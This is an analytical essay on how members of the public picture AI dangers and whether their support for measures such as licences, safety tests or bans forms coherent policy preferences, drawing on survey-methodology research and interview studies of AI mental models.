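# How Non-Experts Picture AI Danger and Whether This Gives Them Coherent Policy Preferences

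## Mental models, policy preferences and five tests of coherence

Psychologists, survey researchers and political scientists study public attitudes to the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Most people who answer questions about AI have no technical training and rely on whatever picture of it they already have, which may come from a chatbot they use, a news story about fraud or a film. Researchers want to know what those pictures contain and which policies the same people favour, such as safety tests before a system goes on sale, licences for developers or a halt to the most powerful models. It is harder to tell whether the policy preferences follow consistently from the pictures, since a person can worry sincerely about AI and still have no settled view of what a government should do.

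Two people who both call AI dangerous may have quite different events in mind:

- Loss of control: an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and people can no longer correct it or switch it off.
- Misuse: a person or a state uses a working AI system to do harm, for instance to break into a hospital's computers.
- Accidents: a system fails at its task although nobody meant any harm, as when a driving system misses a pedestrian.
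- Job loss: employers give AI the work that people used to do for pay.
- Misinformation: people use AI to make false text, pictures or voices cheaply, and others believe them.

Immediate harms are harms that AI already causes or soon could, such as job loss, misinformation, bias and fraud. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

*The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) defines a preference as a ranking over a set of objects. A policy preference, then, ranks one public measure above another, or above doing nothing. "I am worried about AI" is not a policy preference, and "I support regulating AI" is only a minimal one until the person has an alternative to compare regulation with.

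### From a mental model to a remedy

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, used to infer what that thing will do and what would prevent harm. *Reasoning about possibilities* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than real time, so that the results can guide decisions. A model need not look like what it represents. Craik's example was a machine of cranks and gears that predicts the tides. *Mental models* (Jones, Ross and colleagues, 2011) points out that people build their models from their own experience. Neighbours can therefore have different models of the same device.

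In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, for example, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about how they heated their homes and found two mental models of the thermostat. Some people pictured a switch that turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, with the furnace always running at the same rate. Others pictured a valve that works like a gas pedal, so that a higher setting makes the furnace give out more heat per minute.

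People who think of a thermostat as a switch respond to a cold house by setting it to the temperature they want and waiting. People who think of it as a valve turn it up high to get heat quickly and turn it down later, although the furnace cannot work any faster. Kempton estimated from his own interviews and two other small studies that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve model. He had no national survey, so the estimate is rough.

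People can make good decisions based on a false model. Those who think of a thermostat as a valve correctly expect a lower setting to use less fuel, so turning the heat down at night makes sense to them. One woman's husband, who more accurately thought of it as a switch, wrongly concluded that turning it down saved nothing because the furnace would only have to heat everything up again. People's values also affect what they do. Kempton's most articulate valve theorist, a man he calls Bill, believed that a high setting would warm the house faster but often avoided using one because it seemed sinful to him. The remedy a person chooses therefore depends on both how they think the mechanism works and what they consider right or affordable.

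The same reasoning applies to AI. Someone who imagines a dangerous AI as one machine in one laboratory will probably think of an off switch. Someone who imagines software that copies itself from computer to computer has little use for a switch, and may want rules about who can build such software. Researchers can map these pictures through interviews, but they also need to test whether a person's support for a measure is coherent enough to count as a preference.

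### The five tests

A coherent preference should do several things that a guess would not. The table gives invented cases.

| Test | A person who passes | A person who fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stability over time: the same person gives a similar answer when asked again later | Ana backs licences for AI developers in March and again in September. | Ana backs licences in March and opposes them in September, having heard nothing new about them. |
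| Robustness to wording: the answer survives a change of words that leaves the meaning the same | Ben gives one verdict on a medical AI, whether he reads that it is right in 95% of cases or wrong in 5%. | Ben approves of the AI that is right in 95% of cases and wants to ban the one that is wrong in 5%. |
| Consistency across questions: answers to related questions fit together | Carla wants government inspectors to check every large AI model, and accepts that the government must pay them. | Carla wants the inspections and also wants the government to spend nothing on them. |
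| Sensitivity to costs: support changes in a reasonable way when costs or rival goals are stated | Dev supports a safety delay of six months for a new medical AI, but not one of ten years. | Dev supports the delay equally strongly at six months and at ten years, and can give no reason. |
| Match between danger and measure: the measure would address the danger the person has in mind | Elif fears fraud by cloned voices and wants banks to confirm large payments by a second route. | Elif fears that AI will escape human control, and her remedy is a label on AI-made pictures. |

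A person can pass one test while failing another. Elif might ask for labels on pictures every year for a decade, and her preference would be stable but useless against the thing she fears. She might also have reached it by sound reasoning from a false mental model, like the people who turn the thermostat up high. She would still fail the match test, because it concerns what a measure would really do.

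A person who thinks an AI system could kill everyone may reasonably refuse to trade safety for cheaper software, however large the savings. Unchanging support for a policy therefore fails the test of sensitivity to costs only if the person would normally weigh the danger in question against other things.

Consistency has been studied the longest. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, called it "constraint", meaning how well one can predict a person's other opinions after learning one of them. Some constraint is logical, since a government cannot raise spending, cut revenue and improve its budget balance all at once. Yet in the data Converse cites, American adults who wanted more welfare services also tended to be more insistent on cutting taxes. Much of what looks like consistency arises because people learn from parties and activists that certain opinions go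 together, and adopt them as a package. A voter whose opinions on AI match no party's package has not contradicted herself, so the test here counts only logical conflicts like the budget example as inconsistency.

Thinking about questions can also make people's answers more consistent. Converse describes an experiment by McGuire, who scattered the parts of a few logical arguments through a long questionnaire for students without telling them that the parts were connected. When the students answered again a week later, their answers contradicted each other less. An interview may therefore increase the coherence it is meant to measure.

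### What unstable answers mean

Suppose that Ana does fail the stability test. Political scientists have argued for sixty years about what that shows.

Converse used a panel survey, which interviewed the same American voters repeatedly over four years. On a typical policy question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, roughly two years apart. Ten in twenty would have done so by chance. He estimated that members of Congress would have kept their position about eighteen times in twenty, but he inferred this from their votes, not from repeated interviews.

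Converse was more struck by the timing of the changes. If people revise their opinions gradually, an answer from four years ago should predict today's answer less well than one from two years ago. He found that it predicted equally well. He concluded that, on any given issue, the public was split into two groups, one with fixed opinions and one that answered at random. He called this the "black and white" model. An answer from the random group is a non-attitude, made up on the spot by someone who had no prior opinion. If 65% of people keep their side, and those who answer at random keep theirs half the time, then 30% have a real opinion and 70% are answering at random, because 30 plus half of 70 is 65.

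Converse found that the model matched the data almost perfectly on one abstract question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electrical power. It fitted other issues less well, and he supposed that a small additional group had truly changed their minds on those issues.

Converse anticipated the objection that his questions were bad. He replied that they were the questions politicians were fighting over, so trouble in answering them was informative. He also found that people who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers on it, which suggested to him that the questions worked well enough for anyone who cared.

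Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, was not persuaded. He built a statistical model that allowed for vague questions and answer categories, applied it to Converse's own case, and traced nearly all the inconsistency to the questions. He found only slight differences in how well people understood the questions, which is hard to reconcile with a public divided into people with firm opinions and people who answer at random. He also noted that Converse's team had reworded the questions for members of Congress because the simple versions were so difficult to answer. This considerably weakens the contrast between politicians and voters.

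### Separating noise from change

The arithmetic behind Achen's correction applies equally to a survey about AI. It treats each answer as the person's real opinion plus random noise, from a vague word or a passing mood. A question's reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences of opinion. A reliability of 0.5 means that half of the variation comes from those differences and half from noise.

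Now ask the same people twice. The noise in March has nothing to do with the noise in September, so it spreads the answers out without making the two sets resemble each other. If the question is equally reliable both times, then:

observed correlation = true stability × reliability

Suppose the answers to a hypothetical question about licences for AI developers have a correlation of 0.45 between two waves of interviews, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to the others. If the question's reliability is 0.5, the true stability of opinions is 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9. In that case opinions hardly changed, and the correlation is low mainly because the question measured them poorly.

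Averaging the answers to several questions raises reliability, because noise in one question tends to cancel noise in another. If opinion and noise each contribute a variation of 1, the reliability of a single question is 0.5. Averaging five such questions keeps the opinion part at 1 but cuts the noise to 0.2, so reliability rises to 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.83. The correlation between waves would then be about 0.9 × 0.83 = 0.75 instead of 0.45, even though no one had become more consistent.

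With only two waves, a researcher cannot tell noise from change, and so cannot estimate reliability. A third wave makes this possible because only real change accumulates over time. Suppose the correlation is 0.45 between waves one and two, 0.45 between waves two and three, and 0.405 between waves one and three. The reliability is the product of the two short-gap correlations divided by the long-gap one, or 0.2025 ÷ 0.405 = 0.5. If the long-gap correlation were also 0.45, the same calculation would give a reliability of 0.45 and a true stability of 1.

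Converse found that last pattern and explained it by many people answering at random. But the same pattern would appear if everyone had a fixed opinion and answered a noisy question. Correlations for the whole public can't distinguish these explanations, so we need evidence on whether the noise comes from some people or from everyone. Converse's finding that enthusiasts gave steady answers suggests it comes from some people, while Achen's finding of only small differences between people suggests it comes from everyone.

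The correction has limits even if Achen is right. A habit of agreeing with whatever the interviewer reads out would recur in every wave, so the formula would count it as opinion. Averaging also loses detail that a legislator drafting a bill needs. An average of five questions may show that someone firmly wants stricter rules on AI in general, but not whether they would choose licences over fines.

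### Answers as samples of what is in mind

Converse and Achen both assumed that a person who has an attitude on an issue has only one. Zaller and Feldman (1992) dropped this assumption in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They argue that people hold a mix of "considerations", reasons for favouring one side or the other, and that on most issues these conflict. A question brings some of them to mind, more often those the person has thought about recently, and the person answers by averaging them. Someone who rarely thinks about the issue may have just one consideration available, which then determines the answer.

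In their best example, a teacher told interviewers in May that the government should spend more because education was in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted less spending because the government was too big, and did not mention education. The teacher seems to have held both views all along and drawn on a different one each time.

To test the idea, Zaller and Feldman used a survey in which interviewers asked people to talk through three policy questions in their own words. When interviewers made people stop and think before answering, roughly 75% showed some sign of conflict on each issue. When people only explained an answer they had just given, 36% to 48% did. The measure is rough, since coders had to decide which side each remark favoured and disagreed in 10% to 15% of cases. But it is direct evidence of mixed feelings, which supporters of the two older accounts had not looked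 for.

People seem likely to have mixed feelings about AI. Someone may like the translation app on their phone and also fear for their job, and their answer to a poll on regulation will reflect whichever thought comes to mind. They have opinions but no settled way of weighing them against each other. Zaller later found a large gap in his theory as he set it out in a 1992 book. It dealt with opinion that follows political leaders and neglected opinion that leaders barely influence, such as fear of communism and hatred of taxes. Fear of machines could conceivably be another example.

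The most recent entry in the dispute rejects both of the original explanations. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, put the same two-way choice to people twice within one survey, with other questions in between. Most of these were conjoint questions, in which people choose between candidates or proposals whose features vary at random. Across 53 surveys an average of 23% changed their answer within minutes. Rewriting four questions to current standards made no significant difference. Nor did putting the same reminder before both askings, which should have steadied the answers if the preceding question decides which considerations come to mind. (Considerations can come to mind for other reasons, so this does not sink Zaller and Feldman.)

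Jenke and King attribute much of the switching to randomness in people themselves. In one experiment they told respondents that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, gave no other information, and asked them to vote in four separate contests. The best strategy is to pick A every time, but across eight such experiments about half of the respondents did not. If people often choose in proportion to their leanings, their answers will vary even when their leanings stay constant. Someone who leans 87 to 13 towards licences and chooses in that proportion would answer two identical questions differently about 23% of the time.

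The 23% is a useful baseline whichever explanation of it is right. If a fifth of people switch sides in a survey about AI, that instability isn't peculiar to AI. The reliability calculation also still holds, because averaging cancels random noise whether it comes from the question or from the person answering.

### Two kinds of framing

Testing robustness to wording means rewording a question and seeing whether the answers change. The difficulty is knowing whether the question still means the same thing, though this looks like the easiest of the tests to run.

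The classic demonstration is the disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 people to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and that the country had to choose between two programmes. Programme A would save 200 people for certain. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose A. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under A, 400 people would die, and under B there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Druckman reports that 78% of this group chose B. Support for A was therefore 50 points lower in the second group, although saving 200 out of 600 people and losing 400 out of 600 are the same outcome.

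This is equivalence framing, which describes the same facts in different but logically equivalent words. Someone whose choice depends on the wording fails the test, since no fact about the programmes could justify the switch. A government trying to follow public opinion would not know which programme to adopt. Real questionnaires can have the same problem. In the mid-1970s, 44% to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it.

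Emphasis framing draws attention to one aspect of an issue rather than another. Druckman's examples include a Ku Klux Klan rally, which people judge differently when they hear it described as a matter of free speech than when they hear it described as a threat to public safety. Both descriptions are true. Question order can also change people's answers. When an interviewer asked Americans only whether communist reporters should be admitted to the country, 36% said yes. The figure was 73% when the interviewer first asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters, because that question brought fairness to mind.

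An emphasis effect is much weaker evidence of incoherence. Telling one group that AI could help find new medicines, and another that it could help someone make a poison, gives them different reasons to support or oppose regulation. If their support then differs, they may simply be responding to what they heard, as Zaller and Feldman's account predicts. Druckman concludes that citizens mostly use frames competently, with isolated exceptions. It is also unclear how far findings from the disease problem apply to ordinary politics. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman observe in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions* that almost none of the large literature on framing has tested equivalent descriptions of real problems and their possible solutions.

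### Changed minds and steady majorities

A person who changes position after a new argument has not failed the stability test. Farid might support a ban on AI in hiring because he thinks the software is biased, then drop his support after learning that human recruiters at the firms he had in mind were more biased than the software. He still wants fair hiring, so it would be odd if his view of the ban had not changed. Under Jenke and King's definition, a different answer counts as instability only if nothing material has changed between the two questions.

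It can be hard to tell whether an argument was new to someone or only reminded them of something they knew. A survey experiment, which gives randomly chosen groups different texts and compares their answers, will show a shift either way. Asking the same people again some weeks later helps. If Farid learned something, he should still oppose the ban. If he was only reminded, the effect will probably have faded and his answers will be as mixed as before.

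The opposite mistake is to infer from a stable poll that individuals' opinions are stable. Zaller and Feldman report a survey that asked the same Americans in January and June 1980 whether their country should try hard to get along with Russia. Their figures add up to about 41% favouring cooperation in January and 43% in June, but only half of the respondents gave the same answer both times. About 16% of the sample had stopped favouring cooperation and 18% had started, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the totals.

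So polls could find 60% support for an AI law year after year even if many people kept switching sides. If everyone chose yes or no at random, support would be about 50%, so a lasting 60% means that either some people really lean towards the law or the question tips undecided people towards yes every time. To find out which, researchers have to ask the same people again, using different wording for at least some of them.

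## Interviews and open answers: how people picture AI danger

To find out which AI dangers people imagine unprompted, researchers have to let them talk or write freely, because a poll that lists "job loss" and "robots taking over" as possible answers suggests those dangers to them. Open answers matter most when checking whether the policies people support match the dangers they picture, since answering "support" in a poll doesn't show which danger the person wanted the measure to prevent.

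### The mental models method

The best-known procedure comes from risk communication, the study of how to inform people about hazards. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001), in *Our Mental Models Approach*, a chapter of their book *Risk Communication*, complained that communicators usually ask technical experts what the public ought to hear and then pass the draft around the office for approval. Nobody in that chain finds out what the audience already believes. The alternative, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, begins with three pieces of research:

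1. Researchers collect what specialists know about the hazard and draw it as an influence diagram. Each factor is a node, and an arrow joins two nodes when knowing about one should change a prediction about the other.
2. They interview members of the public with open questions. The interviewer covers the topics in the diagram, but people describe the hazard in their own words and can bring up things the experts left out.
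3. They turn the beliefs they heard into a questionnaire and give it to a larger sample, to count how many people hold each one. Morgan and colleagues call this a confirmatory questionnaire.

*Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Kara Morgan and Fischhoff, 2023) gives two examples of why these interviews are useful. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, and homeowners can readily fix the problem. But the people interviewed thought of it as a lasting contaminant, like the waste at a toxic dump. Someone who believes this has little reason to test for radon, because they think a house with a bad result can't be repaired. In Kenya, farmers were refusing a chemical dip that disinfects poultry carcasses, and the experts had not realised that shoppers were afraid of the chemicals.

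*Creating Effective, Evidence-Based Video Communication of Public Health Science (COVCOM Study)*, the plan for a Norwegian study, repeats the advice to interview about 10 to 15 people, as varied as possible. If 30% of the public holds a belief, the chance that none of 15 randomly chosen people holds it is 0.7¹⁵, or about 0.5%. For a belief that only 5% hold, the chance is 46%. A dozen or so interviews will therefore turn up most of the common beliefs and miss many of the rare ones. They are too few to give a useful estimate of what percentage of the public holds each belief, which is why the method has a third step.

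Researchers have used the method on dozens of hazards, including climate change. It is harder to apply to AI because experts disagree about what belongs in the diagram. Some AI researchers would include human extinction and others would not, so the choice of experts partly determines which members of the public appear confused.

### Long interviews about AI

The FrameWorks Institute, a US non-profit that advises campaigners on how to word their messages, comes closest to the full method. In *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*, Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues (2021) first asked 11 researchers and advocates about predictive algorithms, which estimate things like where crime will happen or which child is at risk. The resulting list of key ideas covers biased data, weak oversight and the people who design the systems, but not loss of control.

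FrameWorks then interviewed 25 members of the public for about two hours each in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. According to the accompanying methods paper, FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating about the Social Implications of AI* (2021), the analysts were looking for "cultural models", assumptions that people in a culture share and rarely notice. They normally report a model only if it appears in a large majority of the interviews.

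Participants mostly thought of AI as clever devices. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and Fitbit wristbands came to mind more readily than robots taking over. People talked about data that someone "fed" into AI and answers that it "spits out", with little idea of what happened in between. On that view, accurate data must give accurate answers. Participants missed the experts' main worry, which was that even accurate arrest records reflect where the police patrol most.

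The participants also thought of prediction as a kind of seeing. They imagined AI catching a crime or an illness as it happened, or foreseeing it as a fortune teller would. Most approved of this, and one suggested implanting chips in at-risk children so that social workers could watch over them at all hours. These people saw AI surveillance as a remedy for other dangers and thought only wrongdoers had anything to fear from it.

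The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a more open study, which did not start from an expert diagram. In *Reflection of Its Creators*, Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts. They asked both groups nearly the same questions, beginning with "When you hear Artificial Intelligence, or AI, what do you think of?" Both groups described AI largely by comparing it with people on traits they considered distinctively human. Both also raised ethics, usually because people make and use AI. The public and the experts had similar views but expressed them a little differently.

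That similarity may be partly due to who took part. Of the 25 members of the public, 20 had at least a bachelor's degree, 11 said they knew a moderate amount about AI, and nobody was 60 or older. A less educated group might have sounded less like the experts. Jensen and colleagues also did not include a question about laws or regulation in their interview guide. They asked what would make people trust AI more, which could lead some participants to suggest remedies, but they did not design the interviews to find out what people wanted governments to do.

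The FrameWorks Institute studied public views again between 2022 and 2024, using 100 short interviews, six focus groups and several surveys. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports much the same assumptions as before, that AI is a helpful product and that when it does harm, someone has misused it. It also describes people who see AI as humanity's rival, which will take jobs and make everyone lazier. These findings, published in May 2026, may already be out of date because the newest interviews behind them date from August 2024.

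### Short answers from large samples

Other researchers have collected short answers from many people instead of holding long interviews. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 1,000 Americans a month, over 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" People completed the sentence "AI is like … because …". The researchers removed answers that looked chatbot-written, which left 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group these by meaning into 50 clusters, then merged those by hand into 20.

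The most common comparisons were with a tool such as a calculator or an engine (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Assistants and robots accounted for 8% each. Only 57 people, or 0.5%, compared AI to a thief. Answers under the same label varied a lot, including in how frightening they were. One "robot" answer referred to the Terminator, while another described a machine that "tries to think" but has no feelings.

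Cheng and colleagues also measured how human-like each metaphor made AI sound. They used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" is more natural than "it is a teacher". Human-like metaphors became 34% more common over the period. Metaphors also grew warmer, as friends, teachers and assistants became more common relative to computers and search engines, but they suggested slightly less competence.

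One respondent in 200 called AI a thief, but that isn't an estimate of how many Americans think AI steals, because the question was about how AI works. A person who resents AI companies for copying novels can still say that AI works like a search engine. The sample matched the US population on age, sex, ethnicity and education, but it consisted of people who take online surveys for pay, who may well be more comfortable with technology than other Americans. The study also related metaphors to trust in AI and willingness to use it. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, but the researchers didn't ask whether they wanted different laws.

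Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) had a better sample for first associations. In *What do Americans think AI is?*, they asked 5,119 adults on the Pew Research Center's representative panel which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and 8% named robots or science fiction, including films like *The Terminator*. This is a sound estimate of what people mention first, but it doesn't measure how many believe in a robot takeover, since someone who uses ChatGPT daily could name it first and still worry about a takeover.

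The setting also affects how people describe AI. *Welcome to the Brave New World* (2025) reports two national US surveys, one on AI at work and one on AI in everyday life. Workers defined AI in terms of efficiency and automation, while the general public associated it with various everyday technologies. If the same holds within one person, someone who pictures job losses at the office may picture a smart speaker at home, and could give either answer in an interview.

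The richest recent material is the set of spoken answers collected for Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). A US polling firm recorded 1,087 adults answering questions into a microphone between 23 March and 3 April 2026, then transcribed and sorted what they said. The first question was neutral: "Broadly speaking, can you say how you feel about artificial intelligence?" The largest group, 33%, was worried but had mixed feelings. Common worries were lack of regulation, job loss and fake content.

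Later questions were more leading. One asked people how they felt about an AI executive's forecast that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Unsurprisingly, 48% expressed fear or firm opposition, since the question measured their reaction to an alarming forecast. The quotations are more useful than the percentages here because they show how people reason from a danger to a response.

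### Five pictures and their remedies

Five pictures recur in these studies. The table separates the responses people proposed themselves from those only inferred to fit each picture.

| Picture of AI | Where the harm comes from | What respondents proposed | What would also fit (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A malicious or careless user, or wrong data | Government monitoring, training for users, self-regulation by companies, more accurate data | Penalties for misuse; tests before sale |
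| Thief | Someone takes work or jobs without paying for them | Regulation; no use of AI to replace workers | Consent and payment for the use of creative work |
| Human-like agent | A machine does a job that needs feeling or judgement | Leave care to people | A rule that a person makes the final decision |
| Film robot | A machine acts on its own will and takes over | No AI in war | A halt to the most powerful systems; an off switch |
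| Careless company | A firm puts profit ahead of safety | Prison for those responsible; using a more ethical firm's product | Outside inspection; liability for damage |

People who think of AI as a tool reason about it much as they would about a hammer, a comparison that Conklin and colleagues' participants used. A hammer has no intentions, so if someone gets hurt, the person holding it is to blame. A 52-year-old man in Slingshot Strategies' poll enjoyed using AI but thought that "in the wrong hands, it could be very dangerous". FrameWorks objects that people who think like this overlook bias in the system itself and underestimate how much regulation AI needs. That may be right, but someone who fears criminals with AI and wants the government to watch for them still has a coherent preference, because the measure matches the danger they fear. FrameWorks disagrees with them about which danger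 matters.

The same goes for people who explain harm as a glitch. Conklin and colleagues' participants knew that a wrong diagnosis or a wrong face match could lead to a death, and some wanted "qualified specialists" to enter the data. This is a sensible remedy for typing errors, but it does nothing about a system that works as designed and treats some groups unfairly.

People who see AI danger as theft differ on who the thief is. In Cheng and colleagues' study, it is AI itself, because it passes off other people's writing and drawing as original. A 39-year-old musician in Slingshot's poll had the same grievance against companies, which use artists' past work and don't pay current artists. His complaint comes close to implying that companies should have to pay, though he didn't propose a remedy. It is hard to make a machine pay damages, so a person who blames AI itself may have to hold the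 company responsible before any law would help.

The answers about jobs contain fuller reasoning. A 79-year-old woman told Slingshot, "I don't think that robots buy consumer goods", and added that mass unemployment would bring down the whole economy. Researchers hope to hear this kind of causal chain in a mental models interview. A closed question on job worries would have recorded only that she was worried.

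The picture of AI as a human-like agent divides into two, depending on what people take intelligence to mean. Conklin and colleagues found that when participants took it to mean storing information, they expected AI to beat people and were often content for it to replace people in diagnosis or detective work. They thought AI could never look after a child or a patient when they took intelligence to mean feeling and creativity. One said this was as unrealistic as "a dress made of water". The same person may hold both ideas, and on Zaller and Feldman's account, their answer to a poll question about "AI doctors" would depend on whether the question made them think of scans or bedside manner.

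Kendall-Taylor (2026), FrameWorks' chief executive, thinks that describing AI in human terms leads to poor policy. His example in *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* is politicians' talk of "rogue agents" after an AI security breach. He argues that if people treat an AI system as a character with motives, they look for ways to keep it out or punish it and forget the company that built it. This is plausible, but he offers it as an observation, without experimental evidence, in an article that openly campaigns for regulation.

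One respondent, a 62-year-old woman from Florida, said she was totally against using AI in war because "it never ends well" in Hollywood films about it. Other people may draw the opposite lesson from the same films. Kendall-Taylor reports that many Americans expect either a utopia or an apocalypse and think that nothing can stop it, which leaves little reason to support any measure. Someone who believes in an unstoppable catastrophe is therefore being consistent if they have no policy preference. Slingshot heard some of that resignation too, from people who thought job losses had already gone too far to prevent.

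The idea of a careless company hardly appears in FrameWorks' 2020 interviews, where participants assumed that technology firms meant well and should mostly regulate themselves. In 2026, a 75-year-old woman told Slingshot that because profit was the companies' bottom line, "safety mechanisms would be shortcut". Another woman, after hearing that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced more than 23,000 sexualised images of children, said that Musk and the whole company "should all be behind bars". The two studies can't establish that opinion of the industry has worsened, though it may have, because Slingshot asked about companies by name and described a scandal, while FrameWorks asked about policing, child welfare and health care.

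Some people who distrusted AI companies responded as customers, by favoring a company that seemed more careful. Slingshot told them that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, had refused to let the US military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A 79-year-old woman said this made her more interested in using Claude. Nobody asked her whether she would also have wanted a law.

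### Changing the picture

A person's picture of AI danger can match the remedy they favor without one having caused the other. Someone who dislikes big companies may want them regulated for that reason, and may describe AI as a careless company because that fits their existing view. To test whether the picture affects the choice of remedy, researchers have to change the picture and see whether the remedy changes too.

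In a pilot survey, the FrameWorks Institute asked 250 people to define AI and to rate nine statements such as "AI can develop a consciousness". Some defined it as computation or as something that people design and program. Others said it imitates human intelligence, or that it is a sentient being that acts on its own. Everyone then read one of five short definitions of AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data, and rated the statements again. Their understanding improved on average, and 21% said their understanding had changed. The survey had no comparison group that read nothing, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the questions twice, which made McGuire's students more consistent without any teaching.

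FrameWorks' later surveys of 7,867 people included a control group that read nothing. Reading about the people who choose the data and test the programs made respondents less likely to think that AI can run without humans. The evidence on remedies comes mainly from interviews. After hearing AI compared to an amplifier that makes society's biases louder, participants suggested regulation, training for programmers, media literacy lessons and warnings on AI that uses biased information. They connected the comparison to these remedies themselves, but an interviewer had supplied the comparison, and two of the four remedies still put the burden on individuals.

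The most striking change was in how participants saw AI takeover. In interviews and focus groups, some first argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day rule over people, but they seemed reassured after reading that AI has no awareness or consciousness. FrameWorks counts this as a success because it wants people to worry about bias and unfair decisions instead.

But the reassurance depends on the doubtful belief that a machine must be conscious before it can escape human control. A chess program beats most people without being conscious of wanting to win. These participants reasoned sensibly from what they believed, like Kempton's householders who turned the thermostat up high. If they dropped their support for safeguards as a result, their reason would have little to do with the danger. Their reaction also suggests that fears of takeover can be shallow, at least among people who get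 them from films, if one sentence is enough to calm them.

### What people mean by "AI"

This makes ordinary polls hard to interpret, because they usually ask about "AI" and let respondents decide what that means. A 2025 Ipsos poll found Americans almost evenly divided, with 42% saying that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks and 41% saying the reverse. In a Pew survey the same year, 50% were concerned about AI and 10% were excited. Second Raven argues in *What Do People Really Think About AI?* that the two polls disagree because respondents were thinking of different things.

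Second Raven asked 500 US adults on 30 October 2025 whether they agreed with the Ipsos statement "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT, but others had thought of search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic. The sharper division was between people who considered only AI's effects on individuals and the 36% who considered at least some effects on society, such as job losses or surveillance. Among those who considered only individuals, 62% agreed with the statement and 10% disagreed. Among those who considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

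This large difference fits what the longer interviews show, but it is a weak explanation for the conflicting polls. Second Raven didn't repeat Pew's question, which was about feelings and might have produced a different result even if everyone had been picturing the same thing. It also didn't reproduce Ipsos's result. Half of its sample agreed with the statement and 20% disagreed, a lead of 30 points, while Ipsos had found a lead of one point.

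Differences in what people were picturing can't easily account for that gap either. Even among respondents who thought about society, 39% disagreed, slightly below the 41% that Ipsos found, though that group had only about 180 people, so the 39% could be off by about seven points. The two surveys must also differ in some other way, perhaps in their answer options or how they recruited respondents. Second Raven also has a stake in the conclusion, since it uses AI interviews and recommends them as the solution to misleading polls, and it published the study itself in a blog post.

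Slingshot's questions about war are a better illustration, although the firm didn't plan them as an experiment. When it asked what people thought about AI in war, most answers leaned against it. When it asked about the US military using AI to process data and identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, the largest group was in favour. Slingshot attributes the difference to the first question being abstract and the second specific. But the first question had just mentioned fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, while the second described a fast way to sort information. Respondents could consistently oppose a machine that decides whom to kill and accept one that helps an analyst. Reporting either answer as the public's view of "military AI" would therefore mislead a legislator.

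People's explanations of their answers also need some caution. Second Raven's interviewer asked what people had in mind only after they gave a verdict, and a person who already dislikes AI can easily come up with a social harm to justify that verdict. If so, the 31% and the 62% would reflect who was in each group more than what they were thinking about. To separate the two, a researcher could ask a random half of the sample to think about their own use of AI before answering, and the other half about its effects on the country.

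## Rating surveys: which dangers worry people and which beliefs go with support for regulation

Researchers ask a large sample of people to rate the same list of dangers so they can find out how common each fear is and whether the people who have it want different laws from everyone else. These surveys lose the main advantage of interviews, because the list can suggest dangers that people hadn't thought of.

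### Seventy-one futures

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from "improves our health" to "destroys humanity", and surveyed 1,100 German adults from an online panel. Each person rated a random 15 statements, so about 230 people rated each one. Participants used six-point scales to rate how likely each outcome was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and its overall value, from negative to positive. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

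On average, people thought the statements slightly likely to come true (+13), risky (+35), of little use (−5) and negative (−20). They rated only 16 of the 71 as positive. These averages depend heavily on the list, which includes crime, war and surveillance, so they don't measure what Germans think of AI as a whole. The order of the statements is more informative. People rated misuse by criminals as the greatest risk and the second most likely to happen, after self-driving cars.

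In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) put the same statements to 119 academics working on AI, mostly in Germany. They recruited them through their own contacts and published email addresses, and just over half of these experts described their knowledge of AI as "basic" or "well-informed" rather than expert. Only about 25 rated each statement, so an expert average in the table could easily be off by 25 points in either direction, compared with seven or eight for the public.

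| "In 10 years, AI …" | Public: likelihood | Public: risk | Public: value | Experts: likelihood | Experts: risk | Experts: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | −66 | 91 | 78 | −92 |
| determines warfare | 24 | 66 | −51 | 40 | 72 | −45 |
| administers justice in legal matters | −29 | 65 | −43 | −6 | 40 | −12 |
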